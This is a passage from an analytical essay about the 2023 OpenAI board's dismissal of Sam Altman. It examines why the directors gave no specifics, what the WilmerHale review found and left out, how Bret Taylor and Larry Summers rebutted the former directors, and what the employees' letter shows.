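A bigger difficulty is that the directors had examples that did not come from Murati. They had learned about the Startup Fund from D'Angelo's questions, and they knew firsthand that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey, Toner had also checked Altman's claim that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements and found that it had approved only one.

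The dispute over what McCauley had said about Toner also concerned the directors themselves. According to trial coverage by Robertson and colleagues, Altman passed on McCauley's supposed remark to Sutskever, another director. Sutskever, who said he had heard it from Altman, and McCauley, who denied having said it, both voted for the dismissal. They could have described the episode in a joint statement without exposing any employee.

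Protecting sources explains why the board did not publish Murati's screenshots, but not why it gave no examples at all. Toner listed four examples in May 2024 without quoting either executive on any of them.

### Did fear of Altman keep them quiet?

Once Altman had lost his job, the directors no longer needed to surprise him. They could still have feared that he would sue them, or return to power and punish the people who had helped them. Fear of retaliation is a fair reason to leave out names, but many of the incidents did not involve any.

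If the directors expected Altman to turn the staff against them, they had good reason to give their own account first. Their silence helped Altman much more than it helped them. When his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, asked him that Friday why the board had dismissed him, Altman replied that he was as uncertain as everyone else. News of the dismissal also reached a WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives, who wanted to know what he had done. Because the directors had not explained, rumours spread, and people who looked for a scandal and found none could easily conclude that the board had no good reason to dismiss him.

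The directors may have had a tactical motive that none of them has mentioned. Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. From then on the board was bargaining with him, and publishing a list of his alleged deceptions would have made a deal harder to reach. This is a guess, but it fits the weekend's timing better than fear does. It doesn't explain the board's silence on Friday, when the directors had no plan to take him back and the executives were already demanding details.

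### What did the directors owe their staff?

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the directors saying the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. As far as the employees knew, this was true, and it was a fair complaint about the board's conduct. But it was poor evidence that Altman had done nothing wrong, because the board had written evidence that it was withholding.

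The other three directors may have had no copy of Sutskever's memo to show anyone, because he had sent it as a disappearing email. He or his lawyers evidently kept one, since it turned up as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. But by Monday morning Sutskever had signed the employees' letter and was very unlikely to help the board defend itself.

After Toner's podcast interview, Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later defended Altman's character, argued that the directors had a duty to explain the dismissal clearly and convincingly to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only its employees. He thought this duty applied even if their decision had been right. He believed the problems with Altman were not serious enough to justify dismissing him, but allowed that this had not been obvious. He also thought the directors had meant well and did not deserve hatred.

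The directors could answer that their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. A similar argument came up on Friday's call, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her reply was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, since a nonprofit set up to make AGI safe might have to close a subsidiary that was making it dangerous. But nobody on the call had heard any reason to think that OpenAI was in that position, and the executives insisted that the board resign that night.

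Achiam's conclusion holds even if the directors owed the staff nothing. The directors wanted OpenAI to pursue its mission under a new chief executive, which it could not do without its researchers, so persuading them to stay was part of carrying out the decision. The board could have briefed a few senior people in confidence, leaving out the names, before asking everyone else to trust it.

Unlike Achiam, Zvi thought the dismissal was justified, but he was just as critical of the board's silence. He asked why the directors had not obtained written statements from the two executives during their weeks of preparation, and why they had not at least explained themselves further to staff and other important people. He concluded in 2024 that part of the answer must still be hidden.

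Later testimony explains part of this. Asking Murati for a statement would have meant telling her about the plan, and by her own account she wanted Altman to stay. Sutskever had written 52 pages, but only for three readers, and he worried that the pages would leak. The directors had no supporting statements because no executive was ready to make one publicly. That answers Zvi's question, but it makes the decision look worse. The directors were relying on two witnesses without knowing whether either would support them, and within three days both had signed a letter calling for the board to resign.

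Another, simpler reason may be that the directors did not expect to need an explanation. Sutskever, at least, had not expected employees to feel strongly about losing Altman. If the other directors thought the same, they would have expected Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement, and two sentences on the company's website might have seemed enough. This would explain why the board left out even the examples that came from the directors themselves, which the need to protect Murati does not explain.

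Giving specifics was probably harder because the directors' case rested on a pattern of incidents. Toner said Altman could always offer a harmless explanation for any one of them. Zvi observed that outsiders who hear a long list of complaints tend to judge it by a single item, sometimes the weakest. A press release saying that Altman had failed to mention a chatbot would have drawn some ridicule. Even so, a short list with dates would have given employees a pattern to argue about, instead of an accusation they could only believe or disbelieve.

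### While the law firm investigated

After the five days, the directors who had left the board had a more ordinary reason to say little. According to the transcript of The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), the host, Bilawal Sidhu, said in his introduction that Toner couldn't say much at the time because an investigation was under way and "she was advised to keep mum". This is Sidhu's account rather than Toner's, and he did not say who had advised her. Such advice is standard, because a witness who describes events in public can influence what other witnesses remember and can give a hostile lawyer something to quote back at her.

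The new board seems to have wanted Altman to stay quiet as well. In early December 2023, one of his investors, Ron Conway, urged him to do something about the speculation over his dismissal. Altman texted back that he was working with the board and added, "They really want silence."

Toner gave one interview in this period, to The Wall Street Journal. Robison (2023) summarised it on 7 December in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Toner said the dismissal had been about trust, not AI safety, and declined to discuss the details. If somebody had already advised her to keep quiet, she evidently took the advice to rule out specifics but not general remarks.

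Toner said that while staff were threatening to quit, an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, told her the board's decision might bring the company down. According to Toner, the lawyer also said she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations a director owes to the organisation, if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic".

The lawyer's argument was weak if Toner described it accurately. A nonprofit director does not automatically breach her duty by making a decision that endangers the nonprofit's business, and OpenAI had told its investors from the start that the mission came first. But a lawyer who believed the company was about to collapse might have thought the directors needed a strong warning. Only Toner's side of the conversation is public.

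The episode does little to explain why the board gave no specifics, because by Toner's account the lawyer wanted her to resign, not to keep quiet. It may have made her more careful about what she said afterwards, but she still told a national newspaper about it within three weeks.

The investigation ended on 8 March 2024. Toner and McCauley posted their short joint statement that day and published their op-ed about eleven weeks later. When the podcast came out, Toner called it her "first longform interview since the OpenAI investigation closed", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. This fits Sidhu's explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for why Toner and McCauley gave no examples in March.

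### What Toner still held back

Toner said in the interview, "I can't share all the examples," but did not say why. She said she could share the story of Altman's attempt to remove her from the board "because it's been very widely reported". That suggests a duty of confidentiality that she thought no longer covered facts the press had already reported.

A gagging agreement is unlikely to explain Toner's reticence, though some outsiders suspected one. They had learned that same month that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, or even to mention that they had signed. Zvi notes that the company enforced these agreements by threatening to take away the employees' equity. But Toner was an outside director who presumably had no equity to lose, and she was accusing Altman of lying at the time.

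The depositions give a better idea of what Toner had left out. In the extracts Heath published, she describes months of deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board. The directors had considered Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet, and recalled he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". McCauley testified that the failure to add anyone had "exacerbated our concerns".

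Toner also said that Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board in 2023 and whom Altman still expected to return as a director. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. She took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

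A former director would understandably hesitate to tell these stories on a podcast, because they involve confidential board discussions and people who had done nothing wrong. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about what OpenAI's general counsel had advised, and the company could have claimed that advice was legally privileged. A podcast guest can also decline questions that a witness in a deposition has to answer.

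But neither the deadlock nor the donation is a hidden scandal, and neither strongly supports the charge that Altman lacked candor. He argued openly for the candidates he preferred, and the directors could object to the donation because he had told them about it. Three anonymous sources told the Times that the board had worried Altman was not sharing all his plans for an AI chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East in September 2023. That complaint is closer to the charge, but it is not among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed in the published extracts.

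Toner probably left out her most useful example, the one about the GPT-4 enhancements. On the podcast, she was vague about safety reviews. If Hagey's account is right, Toner could have said that Altman told the directors three enhancements had been approved when only one had, and that she had checked. Safety-board records could have confirmed or refuted this, and safety was a subject the directors existed to oversee. Hagey published the account in March 2025, sixteen months after the dismissal.

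## What did the outside review examine and find?

WilmerHale's lawyers spent the winter of 2023–24 reading OpenAI's records and interviewing the people involved in the dismissal, but OpenAI has published fewer than 200 words about what they found. No reporter had the lawyers' access, and the four directors had not used their own to question Altman or the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo. The lawyers were therefore in the best position to establish whether Altman had been candid, and they could have checked the story about the GPT-4 enhancements a year before Hagey published it.

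### How the review came about

Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in a 2026 podcast interview (*Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*) that the directors who had dismissed Altman demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving the board. In a passage that Hartree quotes, Taylor and Summers call the review "the first step we took" after the old board asked them to join. Both accounts can be true, but Taylor and Summers make the review sound like their own initiative, when Altman had already agreed to an investigation to get his job back.

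The two men formed a special committee, interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) names the lead lawyers as Hallie Levin and Anjan Sahni, senior partners in New York. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor, was about to become the firm's managing partner.

OpenAI described the review in an announcement on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale was to review Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They considered the complaints about management and governance that the prior board had received, and other issues they found themselves.

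An exhibit from the Musk trial makes the choice of Taylor and Summers to oversee the inquiry into Altman's conduct look awkward. GeekWire describes it as a text thread from 21 November 2023 in which Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives. He proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself back as chief executive but not as a director.

However, the thread shows Altman settling for a compromise rather than choosing a friendly judge. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman wrote that he would accept the arrangement, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". The outgoing directors also had to agree to it.

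Some outsiders doubted from the start that the review would be thorough. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He said this less than two weeks after WilmerHale was hired, so he was judging what such inquiries are usually for, not how WilmerHale conducted this one.

### What WilmerHale found

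WilmerHale concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman had led to the events of 17 November. In other words, the directors dismissed Altman because they had stopped believing him, as Toner had been saying since December. The phrase doesn't assign blame, and it would fit whether Altman had lied to the directors for years or they had grown suspicious over nothing. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted at the time that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

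In the finding most favourable to the former directors, WilmerHale found that their original announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers, who had seen the documents, concluded that the directors had given their real reasons, whereas many people in November 2023 had suspected that "not consistently candid" was a cover for something else.

WilmerHale's finding counts against the accusation that the four directors made up a pretext, but it leaves open whether they were right about Altman.

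Altman has not fully accepted even this. When Musk's lawyer pressed him about the phrase at the trial, he replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," according to Daily Journal. He pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. This is a weak argument, because OpenAI was in crisis by then, and a board may ask back someone it distrusts if the alternative looks worse. Sutskever had testified a day earlier that the board chose "not consistently candid" carefully, as Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's live blog. WilmerHale's finding supports Sutskever here.

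WilmerHale also found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. That phrase is probably the closest OpenAI came in the summary to mentioning the complaints from Murati and Sutskever.

The directors did get one late warning. Altman testified that when they told him of his dismissal, he said that announcing it in a blog post would throw things into chaos. Lopatto and Field quote him as calling the plan "a terrible way to execute it". The directors answered that it was too late to stop.

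WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners. This finding addressed several rumours that had circulated in November, and it would also have reassured the people whose good opinion OpenAI most needed. Hartree mentions that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell their investors, had an investigation open that winter.

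This finding is about the directors' motives. It doesn't show that OpenAI's products were safe or its accounts in order, since the directors might not have worried about real problems. It also doesn't mean that safety never came up, since McCauley later agreed under oath that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the decision. Her testimony is consistent with the finding only if the directors objected to being misinformed about the reviews and were not alarmed by the models themselves.

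Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley also spoke of growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". That suggests safety was part of why the directors cared so much about being told the truth. Taylor and Summers later relied heavily on this finding when they replied to the op-ed. But the list doesn't mention Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of the candor charge.

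WilmerHale most strongly criticized how the directors carried out the firing. It found that they had acted "on an abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman's later testimony supports this finding. He told the jury that the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why.

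This finding can be consistent with WilmerHale's conclusion that the November announcement was accurate. The announcement described a "deliberative review process", and the directors had deliberated for weeks, though they had investigated very little.

The directors confronted Altman with their accusation only after they had fired him, which was no substitute for hearing his response beforehand. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account of a tense call on which the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall saying this.

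### "Did not mandate removal"

Only the last finding evaluates Altman's conduct. WilmerHale found that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the directors were legally free either to remove Altman or to keep him. The legal standard for both choices is low. Boards have wide freedom to change chief executives, so the directors could have acted within their discretion even if they had badly misjudged Altman. A board can also usually keep a chief executive who has misled it if it thinks the organisation is better off with him.

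Hartree also took "mandate" to mean "legally mandate". Hartree, who is not a lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether the law would have required Altman's removal if he had lied to directors about McCauley's opinion of Toner. After several conversations his answer was "maybe, maybe not", so the finding did not help him decide whether Altman had told the lie. The finding probably does rule out the worst possibilities, such as a fraud so serious that no responsible board could have kept him.

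Some reporters attributed conclusions to the review that OpenAI did not report. Gerut wrote that the review had absolved the board for firing Altman while also finding that it should not have done so. Peers wrote in The Information, in *Altman Is More Powerful Than Ever; Trump's TikTok Reversal*, that the investigation had ended with Altman's "complete exoneration". Exonerating him would have required WilmerHale to find that he had been candid with the directors. A finding that they should not have fired him would mean that they had made the wrong choice, not just that they had a choice.

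### What OpenAI left out

In its summary of WilmerHale's review, OpenAI does not say whether Altman had been candid with the board or, if he had not, whether that was a good enough reason for the directors to lose trust in him.

The summary also describes no incidents. OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale examined the ownership of the Startup Fund, the approval of the GPT-4 enhancements or the remark that Altman attributed to McCauley.

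Hartree did not find the lack of a verdict suspicious. His impression was that law firms usually report facts and legal conclusions and leave other judgments to the client, which may explain why WilmerHale did not say whether the loss of trust was justified. But whether Altman told a director something false is a question of fact, the kind investigators are hired to answer, and WilmerHale may have answered it in private. Hartree expected the new board to write the summary to suit its own aims, as he thought any board would.

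He also argued that whatever OpenAI left out could not have been too damaging, because the new directors would have dismissed Altman if they had thought his behaviour egregious. He overstates how free they were to do so. The company had nearly collapsed when its last board removed Altman, and they knew a second dismissal might endanger it again. They might have tolerated serious misconduct rather than take that risk, and could have sincerely believed they were protecting OpenAI.

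The summary is also strangely proportioned. The November settlement included a promise to investigate Altman's conduct, but only half a sentence of the published findings is about it. Most of the findings concern what the directors believed, what motivated them, what they failed to foresee and how they went about removing him.

The reforms OpenAI announced with the findings may reflect what the lawyers had heard. The board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and created new committees, including one on mission and strategy. The old directors had learned of Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund almost by accident, and Toner said that employees were afraid to criticise him. A stricter conflicts policy and an anonymous hotline would be sensible responses to those complaints,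 but lawyers recommend both to almost any fast-growing company, so they are weak evidence of what the review heard.

The new board followed the committee's recommendation and endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." D'Angelo was one of only three voting board members during the review. Hartree thought that D'Angelo might have disagreed and been outvoted, but Taylor's "unanimously" suggests that he went along. If so, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman for a lack of candor endorsed him less than four months later. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty or concluded that OpenAI could not do without him.

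### Findings without a report

Toner and McCauley objected in their op-ed that OpenAI had given few specifics to support its conclusion and had kept the investigation report from its staff, journalists and everyone else. They evidently assumed that a report existed. Hartree made the same assumption that year.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had not produced a written report. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says the findings were "kept to oral briefings" and the public received only an 800-word press release. In its announcement, OpenAI had written that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", and had mentioned findings and a record but not a written report.

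Farrow says that many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary. He contrasts it with the Enron and WorldCom investigations, which he says WilmerHale also conducted and which produced hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair because Enron and WorldCom were publicly traded companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals, while OpenAI was a private company still in business. But OpenAI was controlled by a charity with a duty to the public, and its staff had been demanding evidence since November.

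A company can have reasonable grounds for keeping an internal investigation private. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the findings, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interests. He said such inquiries are usually meant to identify compliance failures and prevent complaints that the board did nothing. Hartree thought OpenAI's summary was about as detailed as most. Musk had also just sued OpenAI, and his lawyers would have tried to obtain a document that criticised Altman.

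These are better reasons not to publish a report than not to write one. Privilege normally covers a confidential report to the client too, although a court can sometimes order a company to hand one over. Without a written record, later directors have to rely on what their colleagues remember, or ask WilmerHale to go back to its notes. Of the two committee members who oversaw the review, only Taylor is still a director. GeekWire reports that Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

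Accounts also differ on who heard the briefings. In a passage of The New Yorker's article that Zvi reprints, Altman says he believed that all the directors who joined in the aftermath of his return had received them. An anonymous person with direct knowledge of the situation told the magazine, "That's an absolute, outright lie." Altman may have been mistaken, since he had no reason to attend the briefings.

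The dispute affects how strongly the new directors' support for Altman counts as evidence. In 2024 Hartree counted at least five people who had read WilmerHale's report and still wanted Altman as chief executive: Taylor, Summers and the three directors who joined in March. He thought Nadella was probably a sixth, since Microsoft had an observer on the board. If there was no report, none of them can have read it, and some of the three newcomers may not have been briefed at all. Nadella testified at the trial that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Only Taylor and Summers certainly heard the findings, though D'Angelo probably did too.

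The New Yorker also reported that many current and former OpenAI employees were shocked by how little the company had disclosed. Some board members told the magazine that continuing doubts about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation". James Park, a law professor at UCLA, had already told Bloomberg Law in December 2023 that if OpenAI were secretive, "it would seem like they have something to hide."

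Zvi goes further and calls the investigation "mostly fake". He reads The New Yorker's article as saying that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the promised investigation of his past behaviour and look only at narrow claims of possible crimes, to find a way to "acquit" him.

That claim is too strong. Lawyers looking only for crimes would have had no reason to ask whether the board had given Altman a hearing or expected the company to fall into chaos. Several published findings also help the former directors, which would be unexpected in a sham review. A narrower version of Zvi's complaint is more convincing. If WilmerHale was asked whether Altman had done anything that forced the board to remove him, it could have done honest and thorough work without deciding whether he had lied to McCauley's colleagues about her.

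Hartree rightly saw an irony in the former directors' complaint, because critics had attacked them in November for giving too little detail. But Taylor and Summers had less excuse than the directors did. They had three months, a large law firm and the cooperation of both sides, and they did not have to keep their plans secret from the chief executive.

### The review at the Musk trial

The lawyers at the 2026 trial put little of this on the record. Taylor was the first witness OpenAI called. Lopatto's posts about his testimony cover the company's losses, its deal with Reddit and Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI, but don't mention the review. Molo brought up the New Yorker article while cross-examining Altman, but only as another example of somebody calling Altman dishonest.

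SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman attributed his removal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", which is close to WilmerHale's language. The published findings include a breakdown of trust but not misunderstandings, and OpenAI has never said that WilmerHale found any.

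## Does Bret Taylor's rebuttal answer the charge?

At the end of Toner's podcast interview, the host, Bilawal Sidhu, read out a five-sentence statement from Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board. According to the text in Transformer, Taylor was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's conclusion that the dismissal was not prompted by a range of concerns, including product safety and the company's finances. He also said that over 95% of employees, "including senior leadership", had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, and that OpenAI was focused on moving forward.

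Two days later, on 30 May 2024, Taylor and Larry Summers answered the op-ed in The Economist. They wrote that they did "not accept the claims" Toner and McCauley had made about events at OpenAI, and quoted the same finding from the review. They added that in six months of "nearly daily contact" with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" about everything that mattered and "consistently collegial" towards his managers. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) treats this as their answer to the phrase "a toxic culture of lying". Much of the rest was about policy, including a new safety committee, OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, and their agreement with the former directors that AI needs effective regulation.

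Taylor and Summers discussed only one of Toner's examples, the launch of ChatGPT, and made much the same points about it as Altman had. They did not mention the Startup Fund, the safety reviews or what Altman had said about McCauley.

Taylor's podcast statement also credited the review to "an independent committee of the Board" without mentioning that he was one of its two members. He and Summers did say so in The Economist.

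### What OpenAI had said in November

OpenAI had denied a safety motive since the day after the dismissal. Sutskever had told staff at a meeting that removing Altman was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, some employees took this to mean that the directors thought the company was developing the technology too fast.

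On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that after several conversations with the board he could rule out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) prints the memo in full.

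Emmett Shear gave a similar assurance when he took over as interim chief executive. In a post written at one in the morning on 20 November, Shear (2023) said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have joined without their support for selling OpenAI's models. The word "specific" in a post written at that hour is weak evidence for some readers' argument that he would have left it out if safety had played no part at all. Shear later told an interviewer that he saw no significant difference between Altman and the directors in their beliefs about how soon advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be.

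Lightcap and Shear had asked the board for its reasons, so their denials presumably reflect what the directors told them. Toner said the same thing to The Wall Street Journal that December. So in May 2024, Taylor and Summers were using a law firm's findings to establish a point that the people they were rebutting had already made.

Lightcap's denial now looks too broad. McCauley has since agreed under oath that three incidents involving safety reviews contributed to the dismissal, and it is hard to see how those were unrelated to OpenAI's "safety practices". The directors may have told Lightcap less than they knew, or he may have simplified what he heard to calm people. "Breakdown in communication" was also gentler than the board's own wording, because it suggests a mutual misunderstanding, whereas the directors had accused Altman of not being consistently candid.

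### Four different questions

The argument between the old and new directors is confusing because it involves four questions that can have different answers. WilmerHale's published findings address some of them much better than others.

| Question | WilmerHale's published findings | What Taylor and Summers added |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the directors dismiss Altman? | They no longer trusted him, and their announcement gave their real reasons. They did not act over product safety, finances or the other matters on the list. | Nothing new. They repeated the list and left out the loss of trust. |
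| Had he failed to be candid with them? | None. | He had been "highly forthcoming" with the new board. |
| Was his conduct a good enough reason to dismiss him? | The directors acted within their broad discretion. | Over 95% of employees wanted him back. |
| Did his conduct require them to dismiss him? | No. | No safety concern "necessitated" his replacement. |

The published findings do not address the candor charge in the second row. Suppose a charity dismisses its treasurer for giving the trustees wrong figures, and lawyers later establish that the trustees were not worried about insolvency. The lawyers may be right, and the charity may be solvent, but the lawyers have not said whether the figures were wrong.

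The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does little to support Taylor's rebuttal either, since Toner and McCauley had said that they stood by their decision, not that his conduct had required it. A board can have good reason to dismiss someone it could lawfully have kept, even if another board would have given that person one more chance.

### From "did not arise" to "necessitated"

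In The Economist, Taylor and Summers paraphrased the review before quoting it. They wrote that its findings had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". They then quoted WilmerHale's statement, introducing it with "In fact", that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

The paraphrase changes WilmerHale's finding in two ways. First, the finding is about what did or did not motivate four directors in November 2023, while the paraphrase is about whether a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. The directors' motives can't settle that question, because they might have overlooked a danger that would have alarmed a better-informed board. Second, the paraphrase widens "product safety or security" to "any kind of AI safety concern", which could include a worry that nobody outside management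 could find out how OpenAI was testing its models.

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" would have better supported part of what Taylor and Summers wrote, because it implies that nothing he had done about safety mandated removal. But quoting the finding in full would have required them to include its other half, that the prior board had acted within its discretion.

"Necessitated" is also a convenient word for a rebuttal because it sets a very high standard. A concern can weigh heavily in a decision without making it necessary. Read strictly, the sentence in The Economist is compatible with safety having been one of the directors' reasons, but few readers will have read it that way. Reuters reported the exchange as a dispute over safety. In *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala wrote that OpenAI's board had pushed back on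 "allegations" from its former members that safety concerns had necessitated the dismissal, though Toner and McCauley had not alleged this.

### Had anyone made a safety charge?

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus objected at once that Taylor and Summers were attacking a straw man. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he pointed out that the old board had said Altman was not candid and had never said it acted over an immediate safety problem. On the podcast, Toner spoke of "lying", "withholding" and "misrepresenting", and did not claim that GPT-4 was an imminent threat to life. By Marcus's reading, Taylor and Summers never used the word "candor" and wrote about trust only in connection with software. They also left out the "breakdown in trust" that OpenAI itself had reported in March, which they must have known about because they oversaw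 the review.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about Taylor's podcast statement. He checked each thing WilmerHale had ruled out against what Toner had said and found no contradiction, with one possible exception. Since Taylor disputed none of her examples, Mowshowitz thought the statement looked "awfully close to a corroboration".

Marcus and Zvi are right that the list doesn't address the charge, but both go further than their evidence. Taylor's silence about the examples is weak evidence that they were true. Musk had sued OpenAI three months earlier, and any competent lawyer would have advised its chair not to argue in public about what board members said to each other. Two days later, Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims in general terms. Marcus also reasoned that because OpenAI had not called the loss of trust imaginary, "we can safely conclude" that Altman's actions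 played some part in it. They probably did, but OpenAI's summary assigned no blame, and it left out so much that we can't infer from it what the lawyers thought about this.

The straw man did have some basis in the former directors' own statements. In the op-ed, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the oversight of "internal safety protocols", and they cited the departure of senior safety staff as a bad sign for OpenAI. On the podcast, Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever's remark to staff had already linked the dismissal to the mission. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that Altman lost his job because OpenAI was doing something dangerous. It was reasonable for Taylor, as the company's chair, to correct that impression, but he and Summers were wrong to write as if the correction answered the former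 directors' complaint.

### A safety concern or a candor concern?

Whether the correction was accurate depends on how one classifies the incidents involving safety reviews. The best documented of these is Murati's account about the lawyers and the safety board.

One way to classify such a complaint is to ask whether the directors would still make it if the model were proved harmless. If they would, they were objecting to the false report. By that test, the hypothetical case that Molo put to David Schizer at the trial was about candor, because Schizer objected to the conduct whether or not the model was safe.

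But the directors would surely have minded less if Altman had been wrong about something unimportant, such as an office lease. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer said the board should not tolerate what Molo had described because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Schizer was Musk's paid witness, but on this point he was only describing the nonprofit's purpose.

So the directors were complaining about candor, and they took the complaint seriously because it concerned safety. WilmerHale's sentence is consistent with this, because "concerns regarding product safety" most naturally means worries about the products themselves. Taylor and Summers's phrase "any kind of AI safety concern" is broader, and their claim is consistent with the directors' complaint only because of the word "necessitated". A board that can't find out whether safety checks have taken place has a safety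 concern in the ordinary sense, even if every model the company has released so far is fine.

Marcus thought the alarming part of the new directors' reply was their failure to make this connection. He argued that OpenAI's board might one day have to stop Altman from doing something dangerous for commercial reasons, and that it could not do so if it could not trust him. This may be unfair. Taylor and Summers could have considered the connection without mentioning it in a newspaper article, and the conflict-of-interest rules and whistleblower hotline that the new board introduced suggest that it had given some thought to what management might not tell it. Still, if Taylor and Summers believed that the old directors' worry about information was groundless, their article was the obvious place to say so.

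### What the employees' signatures show

Taylor's figure of 95% is correct. The 745 signatures on the letter of 20 November came to nearly 97% of the staff. The figure is also the part of the rebuttal most likely to impress someone new to the affair, who may wonder why almost everyone who worked for Altman wanted him back if he was so dishonest.

The employees had little information about the charge. The directors had accused Altman of failing to be candid with the board, and hardly anyone else at OpenAI had been present for those conversations. The signatories themselves complained that they had seen no evidence, and the fact that there were seven hundred of them does little to make up for that.

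Taylor's phrase "including senior leadership" weakens his argument, because the senior leaders who signed included Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of the case against Altman. Sutskever had called Altman a habitual liar in writing a few weeks earlier, and signed anyway to save the company. His signature shows that a person could believe the charge and still ask for Altman's return.

Toner offered her own explanation on the podcast. She said employees heard very early that either Altman would come back at once, "with no accountability" and a new board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. In her account, people then supported his return for various reasons. Some were about to make a lot of money from the coming share sale. Others loved their team, cared about their work or did not want to lose their jobs. Transformer's summary reduces her explanation to fear, but she gave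 these reasons first.

She said the choice was false and pointed to the outcome as proof. Altman came back, but without his board seat and with an investigation ahead of him, and D'Angelo stayed. Her point is fair about Friday and Saturday, but it was weaker by Monday, because a company can collapse if nearly all its staff leave, and every new signature made that threat more believable. An employee who signed on Monday afternoon was responding to a real danger, even if earlier signatories had helped create it.

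Toner also said that the directors had not wanted OpenAI to fall apart. An anonymous poster on X called this a lie because she had told executives during the crisis that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. In the same article, Marcus replies that the poster confused what the directors preferred with what they would accept in the worst case. Three of them gave up their seats when the alternative was losing the company, which supports Marcus's reply.

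Toner's other main explanation was fear of retaliation. She said employees who had "terrible experiences" with Altman found it very hard to speak against his return, because he would make their lives miserable if he won. The letter carried names, and only about 25 people did not sign it, so a refusal would have been easy to notice. The headcount is therefore less informative than a secret ballot would have been. But Toner was describing people who had suffered under Altman, and nobody has shown that there were more than a few of them, so fear can't account for most of the 745 signatures. Many employees probably just liked working for him and thought the board had behaved absurdly.

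Not everyone on the staff was happy with OpenAI's direction. Rosie Campbell told jurors that the company moved from research towards commercial products during her years there, The Mendocino Voice reports. Her unease about the new directors also came out at the trial.

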